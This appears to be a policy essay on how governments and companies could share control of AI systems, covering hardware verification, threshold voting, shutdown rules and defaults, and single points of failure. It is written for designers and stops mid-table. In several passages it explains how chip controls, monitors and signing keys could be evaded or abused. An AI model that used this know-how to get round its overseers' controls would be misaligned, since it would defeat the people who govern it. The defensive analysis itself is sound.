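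Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors built to the same specification, one from each of two rival blocs. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A secret weakness in one would be useless unless the other had it too, and countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other, to protect the part that compares the outputs. As an example, Aarne and Petrie say this might raise overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

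Duplicate processors protect against one bloc secretly permitting something the rules forbid, but they protect much less against sabotage. If a mismatch locks the device, either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give the wrong answer at a chosen moment. Requiring the two processors to agree is in effect a 2-of-2 rule, which gives each side a veto over every operation.

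Inspectors could also take finished chips apart to compare them with the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling one chip in a thousand. If somebody slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With ten altered chips, the chance would be only about 1%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a country that wants to train a forbidden model on a large scale, but a very weak one against a country that wants only a few altered chips to steal a model.

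### What the chips could not know

Even perfect chips would not always reveal what a computation is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for flaws. The calculations are the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. A ruleset can divide power over computations, but an agreement not to use AI against one another's networks would still need conventional intelligence and diplomacy.

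Developers could also combine several permitted models into a more capable system, and the chips running one model might be unable to detect the others. If weights left the protected chips unencrypted, someone could train them further on ordinary hardware. Petrie and colleagues judge, without experimental evidence, that such workarounds would probably help developers no more than a tenfold increase in computing power would. They advise setting limits low enough to allow for that gain.

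Finally, a state that can make advanced chips could start making them without guarantee processors. This would take time, and the other states might notice, but it means no ruleset can bind such a state forever. A ruleset would bind countries without their own chip factories much more tightly.

### How close the hardware is

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and rated how ready they were. He based the ratings on published work and used the more cautious one when sources disagreed. These are the ones that bear most on shared control:

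| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centres | Currently deployable |
| Remote proof of software, using existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Proof of an AI workload that is reliable enough for regulation | Requires research and development |
| Guarantee processors that verify claims | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires research and development |
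| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative |

"Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires research and development" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. The mechanisms that would stop a determined government do not exist yet, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on equipment instead of trust.

On-chip controls would also take years to develop and put into use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop full controls, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began in December 2026, that point would come between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. He worries that advanced chip factories may by then be spread across more countries, which would make it harder to require the controls everywhere.

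Petrie and colleagues suggest cruder measures for the meantime. The network card in each server could do some of the guarantee processor's work, and locks, seals, sensors and cameras could protect the machines. A small alliance could combine these with a split key and existing trusted hardware to share control over the use of a finished model. A host government could still send soldiers into the data centre, but the machines could erase their keys if anyone broke in. The partners would need their own engineers at each site to check the seals and to make sure that nobody had copied the model before the cameras were installed.

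## How many parties should have to agree

Secret sharing can enforce a 1-of-9 rule as easily as a 9-of-9 rule, so the parties have to choose the number on other grounds. If only a few must agree, a small group can do something the rest would have refused. If all or nearly all must agree, one or two absent or stubborn parties can block something everyone else wants.

### What agreement costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) gave the standard analysis of this trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a group member who must choose a voting rule before she knows what the group will vote on. She expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm she suffers when others make decisions against her interests. They fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity because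 she can then block anything that would hurt her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of members who must agree. The best rule for her has the lowest total of the two.

Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity. Suppose nine governments would each gain 10 from a joint project. Under a 6-of-9 rule, a government that demands 50 of the total 90 for its vote gets nothing, because the others can find six votes without it. Under a 9-of-9 rule, each government has what Buchanan and Tullock call "a monopoly of an essential resource". The same demand might then succeed, since the other eight would rather share the remaining 40 than have no project. All nine can reason this way, so the project may never start.

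At the other extreme, letting any member act for the whole group can be worse than a dictator. In their example, anyone in a town can order repairs to his own street and charge them to all the taxpayers. The town spends far too much on roads, and would do better to let one commissioner decide. They also find nothing special about a simple majority, which is one of many possible thresholds.

The theory has two limits that matter for AI. It counts only harm to members of the group, so people without a vote have no protection even under unanimity. It also assumes that members can't predict whether they will usually win or lose. Buchanan and Tullock concede that it has little relevance where one lasting coalition has a clear advantage from the start. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that, with rules for AI chips, a powerful state might let a large majority overrule it if it was sufficiently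 unsure whether it would be on the losing side. The American and Chinese governments can already guess which rules would hurt them, so they would probably bargain over the threshold as hard as over any later decision.

### Nine key holders

A calculation shows how quickly the two risks change. Suppose nine parties hold keys to an AI system. Each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, meaning it would join others in wrongfully activating the system, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when a proper request arrives. All these chances are independent.

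| Holders who must agree | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 37% | 1 in a billion |
| 3 of 9 | 0.8% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 5 of 9 | 1 in 30,000 | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 1 in 900,000 | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 1 in 39 million | 5% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 in 500 billion | 61% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrongful activation is than a blocked request. If it is 100 times worse, 5-of-9 has the lowest expected harm. Above about 230 times, 6-of-9 is better, and above about 40,000 times, 7-of-9 is better still. Unanimity is best only if a wrongful activation is more than a billion times worse, a ratio that someone who thinks the system could kill everyone might accept.

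But these figures assume that the holders are independent of one another. If there were a 1-in-1,000 chance that one forged test report would fool all nine holders, requiring nine signatures instead of five would add almost no protection and would block most proper requests.

The calculation also assumes that corrupt holders approve proper requests. If they refuse, perhaps hoping for a bribe, the chance that a proper request is blocked under 6-of-9 rises from 0.8% to about 3%.

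Having more holders can reduce both the risk of wrongful activation and the risk of a blocked request. Under a 2-of-3 rule, these risks are 0.7% and 2.8%. The 6-of-9 rule requires the same proportion of holders to agree, and both risks are lower. But negotiations take longer with more parties, and it is harder to find nine independent parties than three. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as a single approver, which would keep the number down, although the bloc would then need its own voting rule.

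Choosing better holders also helps. If the chances of corruption and absence were both halved, the 6-of-9 rule would block about 1 proper request in 1,600, and the chance of wrongful activation would be about 1 in 50 million. Time spent on background checks and finding reliable deputies might therefore be more useful than months of debate over whether to require six signatures or seven.

### Missile crews and the Security Council

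American nuclear missile crews must prevent any launch that the president has not ordered and be able to launch when he has ordered it. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an official Air Force article about the Minuteman III missile, calls the first requirement "nuclear surety" and the second "positive control". The two officers in a launch control centre must turn their keys and switches at the same moment. At one centre, the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *ewo countdown*. The two officers together cast one "launch vote", and a launch needs votes from two separate crews.

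The system also protects against officers who refuse to launch. If one centre tries to block an authorised launch, several others can override it. An aircraft can launch the missiles even if all the crews on the ground are compromised. The Air Force screens out officers who might launch without orders, as well as those who might not turn their keys when ordered.

There has been no known unauthorised launch of an American intercontinental missile. This is encouraging but weak evidence for any particular number of keys, because the missiles also need secret codes and perhaps very few officers have ever wanted to launch one. Requiring officers to act together also doesn't restrain a reckless president, who decides alone. Similarly, a company that required two engineers to unlock its model weights would have some protection against a thief on its staff, but little against a chief executive who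 could give orders to both engineers.

The fifteen members of the United Nations Security Council share the decision itself. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour and no veto from China, France, Russia, the UK or the US. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) traces this rule to the failure of the League of Nations, where any Council member could block action, which led to gridlock. In 1945 the UN's founders limited the veto to the great powers, which would not have joined without it. When smaller countries objected, an American senator told them they could go home and report that they had torn up the Charter, and he tore up his own copy.

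By the end of 2025, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts. Russia, including the Soviet Union, cast 155 of them and the US 94. Since 2011, Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria. A permanent member can also use its veto for purposes far from the one that justified it. Of the Soviet Union's 96 vetoes during the Cold War, 37 kept countries from joining the UN.

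The number of vetoes in the UN Security Council depends heavily on relations among its permanent members. They vetoed 30 drafts in the 25 years up to 2014 and 37 in the next ten, under the same rule. Designers of an AI agreement therefore can't treat the chance of deadlock as a fixed 0.8%. The chance will probably be highest during a crisis between the main parties, when they most need to act together.

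The record is much less informative about the veto's benefits. Permanent members wanted the veto partly to keep one another from overreaching, and it may have prevented wars between them, but nobody can count wars that did not happen. The record also leaves out proposals that countries abandoned because they expected a veto.

### Starting, changing and stopping

Parties can usually try again if absences block the start of a training run. A week's delay costs money but rarely does lasting damage, whereas a wrongful start might. This favours a high threshold for starting, such as 6-of-9 or 7-of-9. But if absences block a shutdown, the system keeps running while the parties look for the missing signatures.

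Different kinds of changes to an approved model need different voting thresholds. Suppose six of nine governments must approve a model, and they approve one for medical research. If any four could then retrain it, they could turn it into a hacking tool that the other five would never have accepted. Adding abilities or removing safeguards should therefore require at least six votes too. Repairing a security hole is urgent and should require fewer, but somebody will eventually describe a dangerous change as a repair. One answer is to let three governments make a repair that expires after two weeks unless six confirm it. Two weeks may be long enough to do harm, so this would suit only changes that engineers can quickly undo.

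Changing the voting rules should require the most agreement. If five governments can amend the shutdown rule, they can take away another government's right to stop the system. Buchanan and Tullock similarly expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their established rights, and lower thresholds for ordinary public business. But a very high threshold also makes mistakes hard to correct. Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members, so each permanent member can block any amendment that would abolish its veto. The founders of an AI project could avoid this by giving the voting rules an end date.

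Critch and Krueger say that some systems might require all their overseers to agree to a shutdown, while others might let any one of them order it. If nine overseers all had to agree, a shutdown would fail 61% of the time because somebody was unavailable. If any one of them could order it, a shutdown would fail only when all nine were unavailable, but there would be a 37% chance that at least one of them was corrupt and might misuse the power.

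Critch and Krueger warn that malicious parties could easily abuse the ability to threaten to shut down a system on which society depends. Suppose an AI system balances a continent's electricity supply and a sudden stop would cost $10 billion. A party with its own power stations could demand billions for leaving the system on. A party whose own cities would go dark could make the same threat, but the others would have less reason to believe it. Even honest parties, unsure whether the system was working properly, could stop it so often that it would no longer be worth sharing.

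Critch and Krueger recommend giving the power to shut a system down only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and suggest that it should probably be revocable if abuse is suspected. But a majority that wants to keep a profitable system running could then override a justified warning by calling it an abuse. Critch and Krueger also argue more generally against building systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. This is good advice, but a system may become indispensable gradually, after the parties have agreed on the rules.

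A rule between these two extremes seems better for most systems. Any one of the nine holders could pause the system for two days, and the pause would then end unless two others joined. On the assumptions above, there would be a 0.8% chance that enough holders were corrupt to impose a lasting shutdown, and about a 1 in 330,000 chance that too few were available to impose one. A holder whose pause failed to win support would need a partner for the next one, so it could not keep interrupting the system alone. For a system that runs a power grid, even two days would be too long, and the pause would have to leave the electricity on.

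Critch and Krueger treat shutdown as a kind of handover. A self-driving car on a motorway can't safely stop steering, so it has to pass control to someone or something else. Stopping many systems at once is harder, just as a hospital can manage if one doctor is absent but not if all of them are absent on the same day.

### What happens when the parties disagree

A voting rule also needs a default, the outcome that takes effect if the parties fail to decide. On 30 October 2026, the Security Council voted on the future of its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco claims. As Lederer (2026) describes in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, Russia vetoed an American draft that would have ended the mission the following April and backed Moroccan sovereignty. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then failed, with three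 votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. Because the Council adopted neither draft, the default applied and the mission's mandate expired the next day.

Neither draft had proposed ending the mission so soon. It ended by default, which suited Morocco much better than its opponents in the Polisario Front, who want independence for the territory. Morocco's foreign minister said his government had known that Russia would block the American draft but saw this as "an opportunity to review certain rules of the game", according to *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026). The eleven abstentions also mattered because, under a rule that requires nine votes in favour, abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

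An AI system shared by several parties could have any of three defaults:

| If the parties disagree, the system | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Its operator, those who profit from it, and the party least worried about its risks | Those who think it is dangerous and lack the votes to stop it |
| Stops | Parties that can manage without it, especially any with a system of their own | Hospitals, businesses and countries that depend on it |
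| Falls back to a limited mode | Users whose work is on the permitted list | Researchers, and anyone harmed by a flaw in a permitted use |

The party that least minds what happens without an agreement has the strongest negotiating position, because it can wait. If a shared model stops whenever its licence expires, a government with a good model of its own can demand concessions each time it is asked to sign a renewal. If the model keeps running after the licence expires, the operator has little reason to discuss its partners' worries.

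Aarne and Petrie consider whether it might be good to let any single approver halt AI development by withholding its signature. Development would then need the consent of every major party, which they think could be justified when the risks may be global and even existential. They also mention the argument that this leverage could help a group win a fairer share of the benefits or stricter safety rules. They think the veto would work best if it covered only research chips, while chips that run existing systems fell back on a baseline of permitted uses. That seems right, because a halt to research would mainly hurt developers and so give a party much less power to extort than a halt to hospitals and electricity would.

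Inspections should continue by default, which is the opposite of the default for research. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran, although eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it. Britain maintains that the sanctions remain in force, which Russia and China dispute, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). If Britain is right, every country must still obey the sanctions, but the Council has lost its main source of independent reports on who is breaking them. An AI agreement could avoid this by letting permission to train expire while inspectors keep their access until the parties vote to remove them.

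A limited mode is the most sensible default for systems that people rely on every day, but the parties have to agree on it in advance and test it. They also need a rule for ending it. If returning to normal operation takes six votes, any four parties that are content with the limited mode can keep it in place indefinitely.

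## How central actors limit the sharing of power

A voting rule sets how many parties must agree, but it doesn't ensure that they can vote freely. Suppose nine governments have one vote each, and one of them supplies the computers that run the other eight's hospitals. If its minister hints before a vote that deliveries may be late this year, several of the others will probably support whatever he proposes, even though nobody has broken a rule and all nine votes still count equally.

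People often call such a government central, which can mean any of three things. A party is central in the strict sense when much of a network's traffic, supply or decisions passes through it. A clerk who forwards every message between nine governments is central, but the governments could replace the clerk within a week. A party is pivotal when changing its mind would change the outcome, as New Zealand is in any decision that has to be unanimous, even if nothing passes through it. A party is hard to replace when the others cannot soon get what it provides elsewhere. A factory that makes an essential valve may have one customer and no vote, yet it could halt production for a year.

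### Being central and being needed

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined power as the other side's dependence:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

One actor depends more on another the more it wants what the other can provide, and less the more easily it can get this elsewhere. A cloud company can therefore have great power over a start-up that has nowhere else to run its model, and very little over the government that licenses its data centres. Emerson adds that when two actors depend on each other equally, each still has power over the other. An AI company and its only cloud provider might be in this position, and each could force painful concessions from the other.

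An experiment from 1983 shows how different this is from being central. The sociologist Karen Cook and her colleagues had people bargain over points in small networks, and Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, reports the results. In one network, five people formed a line. Any two neighbours could divide 24 points if they agreed how to split them, but each person could make only one deal per round. (The experiments also allowed some deals worth only eight points.)

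The two people next to the middle did best, even though the person in the middle was the most central by every usual measure. Of the 24 points in each deal, they kept an average of 13.97 when dealing with the middle person, leaving about 10, and 15.43 when dealing with someone at an end, leaving about 8.6. The people at the ends accepted poor deals because they had no other good partner. Both of the middle person's possible partners could deal with someone at an end instead, so neither had much to fear if the middle person walked away. Computer simulations of networks with 7, 10 and 13 members gave the same pattern.

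Bonacich proposed a measure of centrality that can account for this. Leaving out a constant that only affects the scale, each position's score is the sum, over all its partners, of

1 + β × the partner's score

If β is positive, well-connected partners raise a position's score. If β is negative, they lower it, because a partner with many options is hard to bargain with. For the line of five, the formula gives these scores:

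| Position | β = 0.4 | β = 0 | β = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 6.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Next to the middle | 6.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| End | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The positions rank in the same order in the right-hand column as they did in the experiment. Bonacich recommends a positive β for networks in which one exchange makes others possible, as when people pass on news, and a negative β for networks in which a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another.

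The AI industry has both features. A cloud company cannot rent out chips until a factory has made them, and the factory needs machines from another company, so a firm that everything passes through can gain from its position. But a chip sold to one buyer is no longer available to the next, and in that case the seller's power comes from buyers having no other supplier. Identifying the powerful companies therefore requires knowing everyone's alternatives as well as who deals with whom. Bonacich also warns that his measure leaves out differences in what the parties have to offer, and Nvidia and a firm that resells its chips differ enormously in this respect.

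### What nine votes are worth

A party's number of votes can be as misleading about its power as its number of connections. In the 1960s the American lawyer John Banzhaf drew attention to the board of Nassau County in New York, where six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and a decision needed 58. Any two of the three members with the most votes could reach 58 together, and no group could reach it without two of them, so the member with 21 votes never made a difference.

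Banzhaf measured power by considering every possible combination of yes and no votes. A member is decisive in a combination if the decision passes but would fail if that member switched to no. The Banzhaf index is a member's share of all decisive cases. In Nassau County, the three largest members each had an index of one third, and the other three had an index of zero.

The same method applies to the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI, the joint project that MacAskill describes for Forethought. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%, which this calculation divides equally among them. Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States would have all the power over them, an index of 100%.

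Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. None can pass without the United States, because everyone else together has only 48% of the votes. If countries outside the founding group supply any missing votes, a decision passes whenever the United States and at least five of the other eight founders agree, which happens in 93 of the 512 possible combinations. The United States is decisive in all 93. Each other founder is decisive in 35, the cases in which the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven agree. Of the 373 decisive cases in total, the United States has 24.9% and each other founder has 9.4%.

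These figures depend on what the outsiders do. If they all vote against a proposal, the nine founders together have 67% of the vote, barely enough to pass it, so any one of them can block it. The draft treaty omits the requirement for six founders. Under that draft, the United States could pass major decisions alone if companies bought the 23% on sale, because companies' shares carry no votes.

| Rule | United States | Each other founder |
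|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0% |
| Two-thirds of votes and six founders; outsiders supply any missing votes | 24.9% | 9.4% |
| Two-thirds of votes only; companies own the 23% | 100% | 0% |
| Any six of nine equal key shares | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The last row concerns the encrypted weights. If any six founders can decrypt them, 130 combinations of founders are large enough to do so, and 37 of those exclude the United States. Its partners could unlock a model that the United States had voted to keep locked, and they could run it, since half the data centres would be on their territory. American negotiators would surely notice this. They could ask for a key split into two halves, with one held by the United States and the other divided among its eight partners so that any five could restore it. Decrypting the weights would then require the same combinations of founders as passing a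 vote, but the United States could veto both.

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but real governments have allies. If Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand always voted with the United States, their bloc would need only one more founder for a major decision. It would have 79% of the power, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have about 5% each. Giving each founder an equal share of the key would not help, because the bloc would already have five of the six shares it needed. The partners' independence from the United States therefore matters much more than whether the index gives each of them 9% or 11%.

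Keeping a question from coming to a vote is also a form of power, and the index cannot measure it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues mention this in *The AI Power Disparity Index* and warn against reducing power to a single number. They propose a broader index that would track how power shifts among companies, governments and the public, but so far they have only designed it. In MacAskill's project, an American majority would probably control the agenda, so the partners could reject a model they disliked but might never get to vote on a safer one.

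### Chokepoints in the supply of AI

The Netherlands and New Zealand would have the same voting rights in Intelsat for AGI. But the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, and New Zealand has nothing comparable to withhold.

Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* how such positions arise without anyone planning them. New members of a network tend to connect to whoever already has many connections. Some services become more useful as more people join, and firms at the centre learn from what passes through them. Once a hub exists, leaving it is difficult unless many others leave at the same time. Firms build hubs to save money or increase their profits, and governments later discover that they can use these hubs against other countries.

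A government that controls a network's hub can use that control in two ways. It can cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened foreign firms that did business with Iran, and the threat worked largely because those firms needed the American financial system. A government can also gather information from the hub, which is called the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage, so a government may benefit from a chokepoint for years without ever closing it.

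To monitor other countries or cut them off through a network's hub, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. In 2019 Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies together had both for SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, so they could watch its traffic and exclude countries from it. On the internet, the United States could demand information from the main companies but had no suitable institutions for cutting other countries off.

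Their two case studies were about finance and the internet, and they had only anecdotal evidence about supply chains. Still, the theory fits the production of AI fairly well:

| Stage | Leading companies | Alternatives | How soon a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | None on sale | Over years, or sooner if repairs stopped |
| Making the chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Samsung, Intel | Over months, as stocks ran out |
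| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | AMD, Google's own chips | Over months or years, because installed chips would keep working |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (United States) | One another, smaller providers | At once |

Control over the supply-chain stages with the fewest alternative suppliers also takes the longest to have an effect. If the Netherlands objected to a training run, stopping ASML's deliveries would not affect that run, because the chips would already be in the data centre. A cloud provider could end the run in minutes, although the developer might then move to another provider. Dutch control over ASML's deliveries is therefore useful for negotiating the terms of a long agreement, but it would help very little in an emergency.

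ASML also depends on others. It needs a light source from California and mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and American export rules apply to many foreign products that contain American technology. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, largely because of American pressure. In Emerson's terms, the Netherlands and the United States each have considerable power over the other, but the Netherlands would probably use its power only in a desperate dispute.

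The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye were more optimistic about networks. They expected several hubs to develop and the gaps between weaker members to fill in over time, which would make dependence more mutual. Cloud computing partly supports their view, since no single company dominates it. But the three largest providers are all American, so switching between them can help a customer in a dispute with Amazon but not a country in a dispute with the US government. When US officials restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, a ministry abroad that had contracts with three American developers was better protected against one of them going bankrupt than against restrictions imposed by the US government.

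Even the American government has had to build its chokepoints gradually. Its limits on chip sales to China did not at first stop Chinese developers from renting the same chips abroad. Nvidia's planned location checks would show where its chips are, giving Nvidia and any government that could demand its records something like the panopticon effect.

Buyers can also become dependent on an AI system as they arrange their work around it. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, points out that countries such as Spain and Chile may use AI widely without controlling the money, computers or supply chains behind it. He does not test his conceptual framework against data, but it identifies a danger for any joint project. Members who joined with one vote each might be much less willing to oppose the main supplier after ten years of building their public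 services around its models.

### The OpenAI board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors voted for it, and nobody seriously disputed their right to dismiss him. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and the directors had no duty to make money for investors.

Four OpenAI directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. When Altman returned, three of those four directors left the board.

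Emerson's theory explains the outcome better than a count of votes. The directors needed the staff, because they had nobody else who could keep the company running. The staff could go to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and had money, computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to look for jobs separately, and their threat to leave would have been much less believable. The staff also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

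Boards often dismiss chief executives, and most do not come back. OpenAI's directors also weakened their position by giving almost no explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. A board that had prepared its case and a successor might have won over enough of the staff. The case is therefore good evidence that a formal right can fail when employees and the main investor oppose its use, but not that it must. Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia in November 2026 followed a similar course, except that the pressure came from the president and vice president.

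When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company. The foundation owned about 26% of the company at that point, slightly less than Microsoft. OpenAI settled the objections of the attorneys general of Delaware and California by making safety commitments, including one that lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop the release of a model. The two boards had nearly the same members at first, so in practice the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

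The role of the attorneys general is the most important change, because neither of them needs OpenAI's staff or Microsoft's computers to do their job. OpenAI has also begun buying computing power from other providers, including Oracle and Amazon, which makes it less dependent on Microsoft. Neither change solves the problem the directors faced in 2023. If they dismissed a popular chief executive now, they would still need a few thousand employees to stay, and several rich competitors would be eager to hire those employees.

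### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep investors from having the final say. The Banzhaf method shows how much the October 2026 vacancy in one of the Trust's four board seats could matter.

With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors can decide every vote if they vote together. If one of those four seats is empty and each side votes as a bloc, they lose that control, because every vote ends in a 3–3 tie that the chief executive breaks. If the six directors vote independently, the chief executive has a third of the power and each of the other five has about 13%. In both cases, the trust's influence depends on how quickly it fills the empty seat. A rule that gave its remaining directors the absent member's vote would remove this weakness.

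Under the share structure in Anthropic's prospectus, the public's 49.9% of votes on general matters has a Banzhaf index of zero, because the founders' company has 50.1%. The trust has real power by comparison, as long as it uses that power through the board. Even then it could face OpenAI's problem, because the trustees do not run the computers or know how to train the models, and the staff know the company's seven founders well. Going public could add to the pressure, because the share price might fall within minutes of a dismissal, and employees could see exactly how much money the trustees' decision had cost them.

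The trust would be in a stronger position if it prepared before any dispute. Without any change in voting rights, it could agree with the board on an interim chief executive, employ its own technical advisers and decide what it would tell the staff.

### Dealing with a central actor

Emerson lists four ways to make an unequal relationship more balanced. The weaker side can want less from the stronger one or find another source. It can also give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, or join with others so that the stronger side has no alternative to them. He warns that people under pressure often change their values until giving in no longer hurts, which is not a remedy because it leaves them as dependent as before. For example, a ministry might decide that it never needed to test its supplier's models.

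The most obvious remedy is to find another supplier, and central actors encourage this when they use their power. The American restrictions of June 2026 gave every foreign customer a reason to want a second supplier. But a user who leaves a hub without the others is at a disadvantage, so governments would do better to promise jointly to buy from a new supplier than to wait for one another. Even with such a promise, a new chip factory takes years to build.

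Removing a chokepoint also has a drawback, because several plans for controlling AI depend on one. If three countries could make advanced chips without ASML, no group of governments could be sure that every new chip contained the agreed rules. Where a chokepoint makes enforcement possible, sharing control over it seems better than replacing it. For instance, ASML could remain the only seller while several governments voted on its export licences.

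Laws or contracts can also bind the central actor, but only if whoever enforces them can do without that actor. Delaware and California can sue OpenAI with little harm to themselves, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. Nobody has comparable authority over the United States. Its partners could rely on the switches and divided weights in MacAskill's plan, or form a coalition and agree to supply it only as a group. A coalition of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would be much harder to replace than any one of them, though its members would have to resist private offers from Washington.

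A central actor that nobody can bind or replace will probably insist on extra votes. Granting some can be sensible because the actor then has more to lose by leaving, but the effect depends heavily on how many votes a decision needs. Suppose the United States has four votes and each of the other eight founders has one, for a total of twelve. If a decision needs nine votes, the United States has a veto, and the result is the same as under MacAskill's rule for major decisions when outsiders supply any missing votes. If a decision needs eight, the United States can pass a measure with any four partners, but all eight partners together can overrule it.

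Lowering the threshold from nine votes to eight ends the American veto but raises the American share of the Banzhaf index from 25% to 36%, because the United States needs fewer partners to win and so is decisive more often. The partners gain the ability to act without the United States if they all agree, but negotiators who looked only at the index might think the partners had made a concession. The founders could divide a key in the same proportions, giving four shares to the United States and one to each partner, with any eight shares enough to restore it.

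American leaders would be reluctant to give up an absolute veto over running a model. They might accept the eight-vote rule for shutting one down, because a shutdown that all eight allies wanted would be hard to dismiss as a plot against the United States.

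## How central components limit the sharing of power

Dividing votes and key shares carefully does little good if one part of an AI system can override the rest. Suppose nine governments share a system of AI agents that defends their power grids against hackers. Six of the nine must agree before anyone can unlock the weights, and all nine helped write the agents' instructions. But an engineer in one country holds the key that signs software updates. He could, without a vote from any other government, send the agents a new version that takes orders from his minister.

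### Finding the parts that every action depends on

The system in this example has seven main parts:

| Part | What it does | What someone who controlled it alone could do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Produces the agents' answers and plans | Bias every decision |
| Weight store | Keeps the model's weights | Copy the model or swap it for another |
| Computing cluster | Runs the model | Switch it off |
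| Coordinating agent | Assigns work to the other agents | Decide what each agent does and knows |
| Tool permissions | Let agents change files or disconnect equipment | Allow or refuse any action outside the system |
| Monitor | Checks what the agents do | Overlook an attack |
| Update-signing key | Approves new software | Replace most of the other parts |

Designers can find the critical parts by drawing the system as a network, with an arrow from each part to every part that uses its output. They then remove one part at a time and check whether any route still leads from a request to an action. If none does, every action must pass through that part.

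Suppose a system has two computing clusters and twenty defending agents that all use the same base model. If the designers remove one defending agent or one cluster, the system can still act through the others. If they remove the base model, the coordinating agent or the tool permissions, it cannot act at all. The monitor's importance depends on where they put it. If every action needs the monitor's approval first, the system cannot act without it. If the monitor only reads the records afterwards, the system runs just as well without it, and whoever controls the monitor can object to an action but cannot block it.

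The update-signing key plays no part in an ordinary action, so it needs a separate drawing, with an arrow from each part to the parts it can change. The key has arrows to nearly every part, so a party that holds it alone can take over parts that belong to others.

A diagram of the official system also leaves out routes that somebody could build. A thief with a copy of the weights and a few rented chips could run the model without the coordinating agent or the monitor. Designers should add back-up copies, spare machines and emergency logins to the diagram before they start removing parts.

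Sharing control of the other parts achieves little while one person controls a critical part. Suppose that control of any one of the seven parts is enough to misuse the system. Six of them require signatures from six of the nine governments, and each of the six has a 1-in-900,000 chance of wrongful use. One person, who has a 5% chance of being corrupt, controls the seventh. The chance that somebody misuses the system is then still about 5%. The governments would reduce this risk far more by sharing control of the seventh part than by requiring more signatures for the other six.

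### Nine shares on one type of device

Several parties can own what is in effect the same component. In the earlier example of nine key holders, each had an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, and the chance that at least six were corrupt was about 1 in 900,000. Now suppose they all keep their shares on the same type of device, which has a 1% chance of a fault that exposes every share to an attacker. The risk becomes

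0.01 + 0.99 × (1 ÷ 900,000)

or about 1 in 100. This is roughly 9,000 times the original risk, with the same holders and the same voting rule. Requiring all nine to agree would be no safer, since the fault exposes all nine shares.

Using different devices helps if their faults are independent. The table assumes that each type has a 1% chance of such a fault.

| Devices | Risk under 6-of-9 | Risk under 7-of-9 |
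|---|---|---|
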